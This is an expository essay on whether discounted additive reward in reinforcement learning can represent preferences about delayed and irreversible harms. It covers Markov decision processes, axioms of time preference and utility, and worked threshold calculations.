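# Whether discounted additive utility can represent an AI agent's trade-off between immediate rewards and delayed or irreversible harms

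## What does it mean for a discounted sum to represent a preference?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent takes an action at each step, receives a numerical reward, and learns from these rewards how to act. The usual score for a course of action is the sum of its rewards, each shrunk by a constant factor for every step of delay. Economists have long scored streams of consumption in much the same way.

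Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. If the hypothesis covers the goal of avoiding harm, some choice of rewards and discount factor should correctly weigh an immediate gain against a delayed or irreversible harm. Whether such a choice exists depends on how strictly we define "represent".

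### The model and its score

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an agent that acts over a series of steps. At step t the agent is in a state sₜ, which might be a square on a grid or a set of sensor readings. It takes an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), a number that may be negative. The world then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each situation. A history is the record of what happened (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on).

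The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Writing rₜ for the reward at step t, the score of a history is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the average of this sum over all the histories that can follow from s, weighted by their probabilities. Every term after the first contains a γ, so the sum equals r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …), and the bracket is the same sum begun one step later. Taking averages gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

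V(s) = r(s, a) + γ · E(V(s′))

The value of a state under a policy equals the immediate reward for the action the policy picks there, plus γ times the average value of the next state. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action that maximizes this sum. This is very convenient, because a single number per state summarizes everything the agent needs to know about the future.

Without the discount factor γ, the sum may not exist. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, whereas the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, recount that David Blackwell took up the discounted sum in 1962 to avoid infinite totals. They also warn that many environments have no inherent discounting, and that γ is an artificial addition in those cases. This matters for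 delayed harms because a γ chosen to keep the sum finite also determines how little the far future counts.

### Two readings of the discount factor

People who want γ to mean something usually read it as impatience or as a risk of ending.

If discounting is interpreted as impatience, a reward is worth less the later it comes. The clearest case is money, where, as Dewanto and Gallagher note, (1 − γ)/γ is equivalent to an interest rate, so a γ of 0.95 per year corresponds to interest of about 5.3%.

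The other reading attributes discounting to the chance that the process ends, rather than to impatience. Suppose that at each step, whatever the agent does, the process stops for good with probability 1 − γ. The chance that it is still running at step t is γᵗ. The agent collects rₜ only if the process is still running, so that reward adds γᵗrₜ to the expected undiscounted total. Summed over all steps, this total equals the discounted sum. The process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats as the effective horizon. This horizon is only rough, since at γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight and the first 300 about 95%.

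On the ending reading, γ is a fact about the world, so it can be checked. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a machine that takes one step an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps. Solving γ¹⁷⁵²⁰⁰ = 0.7 gives a γ of about 0.999998, which corresponds to a horizon of about 56 years. Setting γ to 0.99 for the same machine would mean assuming that it lasts about four days.

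This kind of averaging can hide the certainty that a system will eventually die. In a related result from *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a random end falls at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, and the chance of surviving until then is a weighted average of the chances of surviving to each step. At γ = 0.99, this average is about 0.95 for a system that is certain to survive its first 300 steps and certain to be dead from then on.

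The two readings give the same formula but justify different things, and the one based on the chance of ending is weaker for harms than for rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on states or actions, as it does when a shortcut might destroy the agent. Also, the chance that the agent stops is a reason to discount a harm only if the harm would stop too. If someone switches off a robot that collects cans, it collects no more cans, so the sum should leave out the later ones. But if the robot has poisoned a well, the well stays poisoned after the robot is switched off.

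### Late harms, lasting harms and harms nobody can undo

A *delayed* harm first lowers the reward d steps after the action that caused it. A *one-off* harm lowers the reward at a single step, and a *permanent* harm lowers it at every step from its onset. All three terms describe a harm's effect on the stream of rewards.

Irreversibility is a property of the transition probabilities p. In the standard vocabulary, which Dewanto and Gallagher give, one state is accessible from another under a policy if the policy has a positive chance of reaching it in some number of steps. A harm is *irreversible* if it takes the world into states from which no policy makes the earlier states accessible again. A "communicating" MDP, in which every state is accessible from every other under some policy, therefore contains no irreversible harms. The definition needs a sensible choice of states. If the state includes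 a clock, nothing is reversible, because no policy can return to an earlier time.

A harm can be delayed, irreversible, both or neither. A household robot that knocks over a vase does irreversible damage immediately. If it fails to charge its battery, the trouble comes hours later, and recharging fixes it. A puddle on the floor is neither delayed nor irreversible, while a slow leak that eventually ruins the foundations is both. An irreversible harm also need not be permanent in the sense above, since a designer may penalize the robot only once for breaking the vase, even though the vase stays broken forever.

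The discounted sum contains nothing but rewards, so irreversibility can affect it only through rewards the agent can no longer get or penalties it can no longer stop. If irreversibility changes neither, a repairable harm and an irreparable one receive the same score.

The simplest example that brings these things together is a shortcut. An agent can take the long way round, which pays 0 and harms nobody, or a shortcut, which pays 1 now and causes a harm of size H after d steps. If the harm is one-off, the shortcut scores

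1 − γᵈH

and the discounted sum favours it whenever γᵈH is below 1. In the permanent version the penalty returns at every step from d onwards. Each version can be reversible or irreversible, depending on whether some later action repairs the damage. For the reward to stay Markov, the state has to carry a countdown from the moment the agent takes the shortcut. Otherwise the penalty at step d would depend on something that happened d steps earlier and that the state no longer shows.

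### Three meanings of "represent"

Suppose the designer of this agent thinks the harm outweighs the gain. What would it take for a discounted sum to represent that judgement?

In the weakest sense, the *optimal-policy* sense, a discounted sum represents a preference if it makes the right policy optimal in one environment that the designer knows. Such a sum nearly always exists. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that fixes one action for each state is optimal under some Markov reward. One such reward is 0 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise, so that policy scores 0 and no policy can score more.

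This is a rather empty representation of the trade-off, because H and d appear nowhere in it and the designer had to know the right action in every state before writing the reward down. Bowling and colleagues object similarly to defining goals by behaviour, because it leaves an agent little to compute beyond how to carry out a policy that somebody has already specified.

Even in the optimal-policy sense, a discounted sum cannot always represent a preference when several policies are acceptable. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a case with two states and two actions that is easy to restate in terms of shortcuts. Suppose an agent passes two sites in turn, the state records only which site it is at, and the designer wants it to take the shortcut at exactly one of them, no matter which. Both acceptable policies can be optimal only if the shortcut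 and the detour are equally good at each site, but then taking both shortcuts or neither is also optimal.

A stronger demand, the *policy-ranking* sense, is that the discounted sum put *all* policies in the right order in the known environment. Suppose the agent in the shortcut example can also stand still, which wastes time but hurts nobody. Under the 0 and −1 reward at γ = 0.99, standing still for ever scores −100, because the agent picks a wrong action at every step, while taking the harmful shortcut once and behaving correctly afterwards scores −1. The long way round is still optimal, but the harmful policy ranks far above the harmless one. Abel and colleagues make the same point with a textbook grid world that contains a goal and a fire, where knowing the best policy is not enough to tell whether walking straight into the fire is worse than staying at the start.

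Skalse and Abate prefer the policy-ranking sense because agents in complex environments usually do not find the optimal policy. A robot's training ends with a policy that scores well on the reward but is almost certainly not the best possible, so the robot's behaviour depends on how the reward ranks imperfect policies. If training never finds the long way round, the reward above steers the agent towards the shortcut.

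A designer may not need a complete ranking of policies, since it matters little which of two disastrous policies is worse. Abel and colleagues describe an intermediate standard that lets acceptable policies differ in score, as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable one. A reward function can meet this standard for "at most one shortcut" at the two sites by giving each shortcut a small penalty, so that taking both scores lowest. If all the acceptable policies had to tie for the optimum, no reward function could represent this task.

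A full ranking of policies is hard to express because a policy's score is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weight on each state-action pair is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to use it. With four states and three actions, the designer has only 12 rewards with which to order 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. Policies that use nearly the same pairs get nearly the same score, so a task that ranks them at opposite ends probably cannot be expressed. Abel and colleagues prove that some policy orderings have no Markov reward, and that some tasks remain inexpressible even when the designer can also choose γ. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 per setting, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible. However, a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists for a given task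 and environment, and find one if it does.

The most demanding sense is the *lottery* sense, which requires the discounted sum to rank every probability distribution (lottery) over histories correctly, whether or not any known environment could produce it. Bowling and colleagues set up the reward hypothesis this way. They define a goal as a preference over lotteries on finite histories, without reference to how the environment works. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every history length beyond some point, its lottery over histories of that length is at least as good. A discounted sum that represents a preference in this sense also does so in the weaker senses, because choosing a policy in any environment amounts to choosing a lottery over histories.

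Lotteries also determine the size of the harm. When the shortcut is certain to cause the harm, every H above 1/γᵈ ranks the two options correctly, so the ranking doesn't show whether the harm is slightly worse than the gain or catastrophic. If the shortcut causes the harm only with probability q, its score becomes 1 − qγᵈH, and the designer is indifferent when q = 1/(γᵈH). If the designer is indifferent at a 2% risk, the discounted harm is 50 times the gain. A representation in the lottery sense has to match the designer's break-even point for this gamble and every other.

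Representing a preference as a discounted sum takes more than the standard axioms for choice among lotteries. Those axioms guarantee a utility u over whole histories, and we can define the reward for a step as the resulting change in u, but that reward generally depends on everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues need an additional axiom about delay to obtain a Markov reward. They then get u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t·h is a history that begins with the transition t and continues with h. This is the Bellman equation, except that the discount may vary with the transition. A constant γ is a special case.

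Designers seldom know exactly where an agent will run, so they need a reward that works across environments. Abel and colleagues prove that even when some reward expresses a task in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. Skalse and Abate give an example that bears directly on irreversible harm, the instruction that the agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state. For any one environment, some reward ranks the policies as the instruction requires, but no single reward does so for all environments. Shutting a door is harmless in a building where it opens from both sides and irreversible in a building where it locks, so a fixed penalty for shutting it is wrong in one of the two buildings.

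The lottery sense, though strict, does not capture this instruction either. A history records that the agent shut the door and what it did next, but it may not record whether the agent could have gone back. A preference for staying able to return is therefore not a preference over histories unless the designer includes in the state whether the door is locked.

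## Which assumptions lead to a constant discount factor?

A few assumptions about which futures someone prefers together imply a constant discount factor, though none of them refers to discounting. The economist Tjalling Koopmans identified them for futures without risk, and others later extended them to lotteries. Any of these assumptions can be hard to accept when a harm is late or irreversible, though most look mild. Giving one up is irrational if it makes an agent work against its own goals. Otherwise it is only unusual, and a designer may have good reasons for it.

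### Koopmans's postulates

Koopmans compares *programs*, infinite sequences x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) in which xₜ is what people consume in period t. A harm is a period in which xₜ is bad. The program ax starts with a and then continues with x, one period late. The sign ≽ means "at least as good as", ≻ means "better than" and ~ means "exactly as good as".

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, shows that simple postulates about the utility of programs imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programs. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a page on the history of economic thought, lists five:

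- *Continuity*: a small change in a program makes only a small change in its utility.
- *Sensitivity*: the first period matters, so ax ≻ bx for some a, b and x.
- *Non-complementarity*: if ax ≽ bx for one continuation x, then ay ≽ by for every continuation y. Likewise, if ax ≽ ay for one first period a, then bx ≽ by for every b.
- *Stationarity*: ax ≽ ay if and only if x ≽ y.
- *Boundedness*: there is a best program and a worst one.

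Continuity can fail at tipping points. Suppose a town can pump 100 units of groundwater a year forever, but the aquifer collapses if it pumps any more. If a program lists only the pumping, two almost identical programs can differ enormously in value, and the town isn't irrational to value them so differently. The discontinuity comes from the aquifer's response to pumping, not from the town's preferences, so it disappears if the program lists the water people actually get.

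A planner who cared only about the state the world settles into in the long run would violate sensitivity. Ranking programs by their long-run average reward has this effect. The ranking is coherent, but it gives no weight to temporary harms, such as a chemical spill that people clean up within ten years. HET Website gives a harsher example, in which a planner starves the first generation to death because every later generation gains from it. Few designers would want an agent that ignores all temporary harms.

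Non-complementarity is easier to give up. A town with two wells can lose either one without much trouble, so it might accept money for the loss of the first, unless the second is about to fail next year. Its ranking of this year's options then reasonably depends on what happens next year. This dependence mostly disappears if xₜ records how much water the town has instead of which well failed.

Boundedness excludes harms that can always get worse. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) point out in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* that Koopmans's analysis unexpectedly implied bounded utility because he applied his axioms to every conceivable program. They apply theirs only to programs with a finite discounted utility, so they need no bound. But a harm can grow too fast to have a finite discounted utility. If the damage from an invasive species grows by 6% a year and the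 discount factor is 0.95, each year's discounted damage is 0.95 × 1.06 = 1.007 times the last, and the sum is infinite. A discounted sum can't compare such harms, although caring about them is not irrational.

### From a recursion to a sum

These postulates do not yet give a sum. By non-complementarity, the first period affects the utility U only through some number u(x₁), and the ranking of continuations is the same whatever the first period was. By stationarity, that ranking is the one U already gives to whole programs. Together they give a *recursive utility*:

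U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …))

where V increases in both arguments. Every choice becomes a two-period problem, with the present on one side and the utility of everything later on the other. The discounted sum is the special case V = u + γU. Becker and Boyd, in a survey of recursive utility, say that additive utility dominated economic dynamics because it made the mathematics simpler, while economists pushed the question of its plausibility aside.

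Some recursive utilities are not discounted sums with a constant factor. In one example, each period gives a reward of 0, 1 or 2. A reward of 2 multiplies the weight of everything after it by 0.85, and a reward of 0 or 1 multiplies it by 0.9. If all later rewards are 0, then 2 followed by 0 scores 2, which beats the 1.9 for 1 followed by 1. If all later rewards are 1, they are worth 10 in total at the start of the third period, so 2 followed by 0 scores 2 + 0.765 × 10 = 9.65, and 1 followed by 1 scores 1.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10. The ranking of the two pairs therefore depends on the rewards that come after them.

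Bleichrodt and colleagues call the assumption that rules this out *initial-tradeoff independence*:

abx ≽ cdx if and only if aby ≽ cdy

One assumption is that the trade-off between periods 1 and 2 does not depend on what happens from period 3 onwards. Another, stationarity, is that when two programs share the same first period, dropping it and moving everything else up by one period does not change their ranking. Stationarity extends the first assumption to periods 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and so on, until no trade-off depends on any other period. Utility is then a sum of separate terms, u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …. Stationarity also requires each term's utility function to be the same multiple γ of the one before it, apart from an added constant. γ must be below 1 because a program that is the same in every period must have a finite value.

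The agent that flipped doesn't seem irrational. Suppose 0.85 and 0.9 are its chances of surviving a period. It then takes the riskier payment of 2 when it has nothing ahead of it, and the two safer payments when it has a long future. Initial-tradeoff independence rules out this caution unless the description of each period also records whether the agent has survived.

The theorem of Bleichrodt and colleagues also needs *tail robustness*, the condition that a sufficiently remote future has little effect on preference. Suppose a town prefers a waste site that stays clean and pays no rent to one that leaks for ever and pays rent. If the clean site will instead become an exact copy of the leaking one after T years, rent included, tail robustness requires the town to still prefer the clean site when T is large enough. But if the town cares first about whether a permanent leak ever happens, and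 only then about rent, it will choose the leaking site however large T is, because both sites end in a permanent leak and the leaking one pays rent from the start. This preference is coherent but rather extreme, because it gives no weight to even a million clean years.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

HET Website calls stationarity the most debatable of the postulates. Suppose an agent prefers a two-barrel leak tomorrow to a one-barrel leak today, but also prefers a one-barrel leak on day 30 to a two-barrel leak on day 31. These preferences violate stationarity because the second pair of options is the first pair delayed by thirty days.

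These two judgements are not irrational on their own, because the agent makes them on the same day about different pairs of options. The problem arises if it keeps the same attitude on day 30. The leak is then due that day, so the agent postpones it and accepts two barrels the next day. If it always prefers twice the leak tomorrow, the single barrel on day 30 becomes 1,024 barrels on day 40.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that economists often conflate. Each concerns the ranking of two dated outcomes, such as a small leak on one date and a larger leak on another, and requires that ranking to stay the same when dates change.

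| Property | Do the dates of the outcomes move? | Does the date of judging move? |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Yes | No |
| Time invariance | Yes | Yes, by the same amount |
| Time consistency | No | Yes |

Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. If an agent is time invariant, the way it ranks a leak on day 0 against a leak on day 1, when judging on day 0, is the way it will rank leaks on days 30 and 31 when judging on day 30. If it is also time consistent, it ranks those later leaks the same way on day 0. Delaying both leaks by thirty days therefore leaves its day 0 ranking unchanged, which is stationarity. The other two cases work in the same way.

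The best argument for a constant discount factor is probably that designers want agents to stick to their plans. A standard agent applies the same formula every day, so it is time invariant, and a time-invariant agent sticks to its plans only if its preferences between dated outcomes are stationary.

Violating time consistency is close to irrational, at least when the agent has learned nothing new. The agent in the leak example ends up, without being forced, with an outcome that it would have rejected on day 0. But people can violate stationarity without being time inconsistent. Halevy asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia to choose between $10 or $100 and a slightly different sum a week later, both when the sooner payment was immediate and when it was several weeks away. When those weeks had passed, they chose again. More than half of the students were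 time consistent, but only three-quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. We can learn little about how people weigh irreversible harms from small payments over a few weeks, but the results do show that people can satisfy either property without the other.

Time invariance may be the weak point. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz imagines someone who likes an occasional glass of wine. They want one today, having had none yesterday, but not ten days from now, because they will have had one the day before. This violates stationarity and time invariance, although the person never disagrees with their future self about any particular day. Schwarz concludes that Halevy's result assumes *separability*, meaning that a preference about one date does not depend on what happens on others. Halevy says he imposes no such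 restriction. Schwarz seems right that a dated outcome does not contain all the context the example needs.

Harms have the same structure. A river might recover from one discharge of waste but die after two in a row. It is reasonable to allow a discharge today but forbid one on day 10 because there will be one on day 9. Schwarz addresses this by comparing streams that extend into the past as well as the future. In an MDP, the designer can include the river's condition in the state.

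Time invariance can also fail when several people share a decision. Millner and Heal argue in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that group preferences that no single member dictates cannot be stationary, but can be time consistent if the group gives up time invariance. Suppose two residents discount future harms at 0.9 and 0.99 a year, and their town averages their weights, counting years from its founding. At the founding, a harm one year away gets 0.945 times the weight of a harm now. Fifty years later, the figure is 0.989. Each calendar year keeps its weight, so the town never reverses a plan, but it becomes more patient. This behavior is unusual rather than irrational, and an agent with a fixed γ cannot reproduce it.

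### Adding risk

Most harms are uncertain, so the ranking has to cover lotteries. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory rests on four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Independence*: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
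- *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p.

Their theorem is that a preference satisfies all four if and only if some utility function u ranks lotteries in the same order as the preference and gives each lottery the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary. To find u, we could give the best history a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If a repairable spill is as good as a 95% chance of the best history and a 5% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.95.

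Completeness is hard to satisfy when the harms are very different. A designer may have no idea whether a frog species going extinct in fifty years is worse than a town going without clean water today. Bowling and colleagues note that having no preference is different from being indifferent, and that Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without completeness. Lacking a preference in such cases isn't irrational, though the agent still has to act.

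An agent may think each extra bucket pumped from an aquifer is worth the imperceptible damage it does, yet prefer never pumping at all to draining the aquifer. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. They are irrational by any ordinary standard, because for any amount the agent might pump, there is another amount it prefers.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives an argument for independence. Somebody has tossed a coin to decide whether you get C or an option you choose, but has not yet revealed the result. If it came up C, your choice makes no difference. Otherwise you get the option you chose, so you should choose the one you prefer. However, a regulator who permits any plan with at most a 1% chance of an irreversible spill violates independence, because mixing a plan that has a 2% chance half and half with a safe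 one brings it within the limit. Many sensible people want limits of this kind, so it seems too strong to call them irrational.

Someone who refused to accept any chance of human extinction, however tiny, in return for a small gain would violate continuity. This preference is coherent, but very few people live that way.

### An axiom about delay

Bowling and colleagues need an extra axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, to get a Markov reward. It concerns cases where the same transition t comes before two different futures, A and B.

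The idea is that putting t first should scale the difference between A and B by a factor γ(t):

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

This is a statement about utilities, whereas an axiom should be about preferences. We can convert it by first moving the minus signs to the other side:

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Now divide both sides by 1 + γ(t). The weights on each side become 1/(1 + γ(t)) and γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)), which add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Each side is then the utility of a lottery, and equal utilities mean indifference:

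[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A

No utilities remain. The axiom requires this indifference for all A and B and every transition t, with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

For example, let A be a future without a flood, B a future with one, and t an uneventful day with γ(t) = 0.9. The first lottery gives a 52.6% chance of the uneventful day followed by no flood, and a 47.4% chance of an immediate flood. The second gives a 52.6% chance of the uneventful day followed by the flood, and a 47.4% chance of no flood from the start. The flood is less likely in the first lottery but comes sooner. At a discount factor of 0.9, these differences cancel exactly, so the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries.

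The Markov reward theorem is now only a few lines away. Let B be the empty history, give it a utility of 0, and define r(t) as the utility of t alone. The equation above becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for any history h. For three transitions in a row it gives

u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

and if γ(t) is the same number for every transition, this is the ordinary discounted sum. Bowling and colleagues prove the converse as well, that any utility of this form satisfies all five axioms.

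The theorem also gives the discount factor a concrete meaning. If t is an uneventful step with a reward of 0, then u(t·h) = γ(t)u(h), so a certain leak after one such step is as bad as a leak now with probability γ(t). At a constant γ of 0.99, a certain leak 100 steps away is as bad as a 37% chance of one now. A designer who disagrees with this comparison has the wrong γ, and multiplying all the rewards by the same number will not fix it. In the theorem, the preference determines γ, so the designer can't choose its value to make the calculation convenient.

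The earlier instruction to take the shortcut at exactly one of two sites violates this axiom. At the second site, the detour is better if the agent took the shortcut at the first, and the shortcut is better if it took the detour. No γ(t) between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference between the same two futures. The instruction is reasonable if each shortcut damages a dam that can survive only one. The usual fix is to record in the state whether the agent has already taken a shortcut. Bowling and colleagues also let the designer see more than the agent does, so the designer could keep this record and supply the rewards.

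### From a varying factor to a constant one

This assumption has several versions, and stronger versions restrict the discount factor more. Each row below also requires the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

| Added assumption | Utility of t followed by h | Factor on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h) | Any positive number, which may vary with t |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h) | From 0 to 1, and may vary with t |
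| Temporal γ-indifference with one fixed γ | r(t) + γu(h) | Constant |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | 1 |

*Memorylessness* is the condition that A ≽ B if and only if t·A ≽ t·B, so a common past never changes the order of two futures. It is similar to Koopmans's stationarity, but it covers lotteries. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that each transition t then has a reward r(t) and a multiplier m(t). Under memorylessness, u(t·A) and u(A) must rank all lotteries A in the same order, so they can differ only in their zero and their unit. Therefore u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A), with m(t) > 0.

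Nothing here requires m(t) to stay below 1. Suppose a town moves onto a flood plain, after which a flood would be ten times as bad. Applying a multiplier of 10 to that move represents the change and satisfies memorylessness, but it violates temporal γ-indifference, which allows multipliers only up to 1. Rejecting that limit is not irrational. The multiplier is crude, though, because it also makes every later benefit ten times as large. It is better to have the state record where people live.

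Bowling and colleagues state that memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom when γ(t) can be any non-negative number, but their proof assumes that γ(t) is above 0. If γ(t) = 0, the agent is indifferent between all futures after t, even if it had a strict preference between them before, so memorylessness fails. A factor of 0 makes sense when the process really ends and no harm outlasts it.

What would make the factor constant? Bowling and colleagues get this by requiring the same γ in the indifference for every transition. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, offers an answer in terms of gambles. He starts with endless streams of consumption, stationarity, and the condition that earlier consumption does not affect preferences between later gambles. These give

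U(c₀, c₁, c₂, …) = v(c₀) + B(c₀)U(c₁, c₂, …)

where B(c₀) is a discount factor that can depend on current consumption. Epstein's factor always lies below 1 because he assumes that two streams which agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. If B(c) were 1 or more, putting c in front of two different streams again and again would never bring their utilities together. He obtains impatience for all streams, where Koopmans had obtained it only for some, and he attributes the stronger result to the presence of uncertainty.

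To make B constant, Epstein adds the condition that preferences between gambles on the first two periods do not depend on what happens in later periods. This is initial-tradeoff independence for lotteries. A condition on the first period alone is too weak because B could still rise or fall with v(c).

This condition is hard to accept when two harms in a row do permanent damage. Suppose a farmer must choose between two gambles. In the first, a coin toss decides whether there is drought in both of the next two years or in neither. In the second, it decides which of the two years has a drought. With a constant factor and a harm of H per drought, both gambles have an expected discounted harm of ½H + ½γH, so the farmer should be indifferent. But if two dry years in a row kill the orchard, the farmer has good reason to prefer the second gamble. Epstein's varying factor allows for this preference,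 because a bad year can raise the weight of the next one. It is also not unusual to let the factor vary when steps have very different lengths or when one of them causes irreversible harm, since a constant factor fits those cases poorly.

The strongest assumption in the table has a slightly misleading name. By *additivity*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mean that

p(h₁·A) + (1 − p)C ≽ p(h₁·B) + (1 − p)D

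holds for one past h₁ if and only if it holds for any other past h₂ in its place. The past must leave both the order of two futures and the size of the difference between them unchanged. To see what follows, start with the trivial fact that ½h + ½(nothing) ~ ½(nothing) + ½h. Now put t before h on the left and before "nothing" on the right. Additivity preserves the indifference, so r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), and m(t) must be 1 unless h is worth nothing.

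So a discounted sum with γ below 1 violates additivity in this sense, even though it adds up rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recover the constant factor by adding a 1 − γ chance that the process ends at each step. This again interprets discounting as a chance of ending, and it has the same problem with harms that outlast the agent.

Additivity suits late harms well in one respect, because poisoning a well in fifty years counts as much as poisoning one today. But it is hard to accept for permanent harms. Suppose a shortcut saves a thousand lives but leaves a faint smell over a valley forever. If each day of the smell adds the same amount of harm, however small, the total eventually exceeds the value of the lives. Someone who takes the shortcut anyway has given up additivity, and doing so is not irrational.

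## How much can a late or permanent harm count?

At a discount factor of 0.99, a harm 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its weight. The shortcut, which pays 1 now and causes a harm after d steps, scores 1 − γᵈH if the harm is one-off, so H has to exceed 1/γᵈ to deter the agent. A permanent harm of h per step adds up to γᵈh/(1 − γ), so h has to exceed (1 − γ)/γᵈ. For a delay of 1,000 steps, this gives the following thresholds, as multiples of the benefit:

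| Discount factor | One-off harm needed to deter the agent | Permanent harm per step needed to deter the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 23,200 | 232 |
| 0.999 | 2.7 | 0.0027 |

Few designers could say whether a discount factor of 0.99 or 0.999 describes their goal better, but the choice changes the one-off threshold about 8,500-fold.

A designer who knows the delay can make up for it with a larger penalty. Suppose the benefit counts as 1 and the harm should count as 2. A penalty of about 46,300 is right at a delay of 1,000 steps. But if the same damage can also happen after ten steps, the discounted penalty is about 41,900, and the agent will give up a benefit of 40,000 to avoid a harm that should count as 2.

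### Why some delay always wins

For any γ below 1 and any limit on the size of the penalty, some delay makes the shortcut worthwhile. Suppose the penalty can't exceed K. Since γᵈ shrinks towards 0 as d grows, γᵈK falls below 1 as soon as

d > ln K / ln(1/γ)

At γ = 0.99, a penalty of a million no longer outweighs an immediate reward of 1 once it is delayed by 1,375 steps. For a penalty of a billion, the limit is 2,062 steps, because each tenfold increase adds only 229. Making the harm permanent, so that the penalty recurs at every step, multiplies its discounted total by 100, which adds 458 steps.

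The same argument applies however a harm is spread over time. If every reward lies between −R and R, rewards from step d onwards can change the difference in value between two plans by at most 2Rγᵈ/(1 − γ). For any fixed positive gain, this bound is smaller than the gain when d is large enough, even if the harm is the end of all life and the designer gives it the worst reward available.

If the designer knows the longest possible delay before setting the penalty, some finite penalty is large enough, but no bounded penalty works for an agent that may meet delays of any length. A discount curve that falls more slowly than γᵗ would change the numbers, though it has its own difficulties. The tiny weight on a distant harm would be correct if γ were the chance that the world, and not just the agent, survives each step.

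Discounting can also cause problems when a harm begins immediately, because it caps the total weight of a permanent cost of h per step at h/(1 − γ). *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a robot on a line that starts at position 0 and has its goal at position 5. A move from position x costs x + 1, so walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which the robot stops and incurs no further cost. It can instead stay at position 0 by repeatedly trying to move left, which costs 1 per step.

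At γ = 0.9, the walk has a discounted cost of about 11.4, while staying at position 0 forever has a discounted cost of 10. The optimal policy therefore never reaches the goal, even though staying has an infinite undiscounted cost. The robot starts walking only if γ is above about 0.916. Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever the robot can reach the goal but can also move in a cycle, there are costs and a discount factor for which the optimal policy never reaches the goal. They concede that a careful choice of γ might prevent this, but they consider discounting a poor heuristic for robots and would rather minimize the real cost in time, energy or money.

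### Charging for the harm in advance

Within the standard model, the designer can subtract the expected harm from the reward when the agent acts. If a shortcut earns an immediate reward of 1 but has a 2% chance of causing a flood with a harm of 30, the designer sets its reward to 1 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.4. This solves the arithmetic problem because the delay no longer affects the calculation, and the reward is still Markov.

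This solution depends on the 2% risk estimate being accurate, and getting that estimate right is the hard part. If the true risk is 4%, the reward should be −0.2, and the agent takes a shortcut that it should refuse. The score also no longer represents a preference over histories, because a history in which the agent takes the shortcut and the flood comes gets the same score as one in which it takes the shortcut and no flood follows. The reward therefore ranks policies correctly only in environments where the estimate is right.

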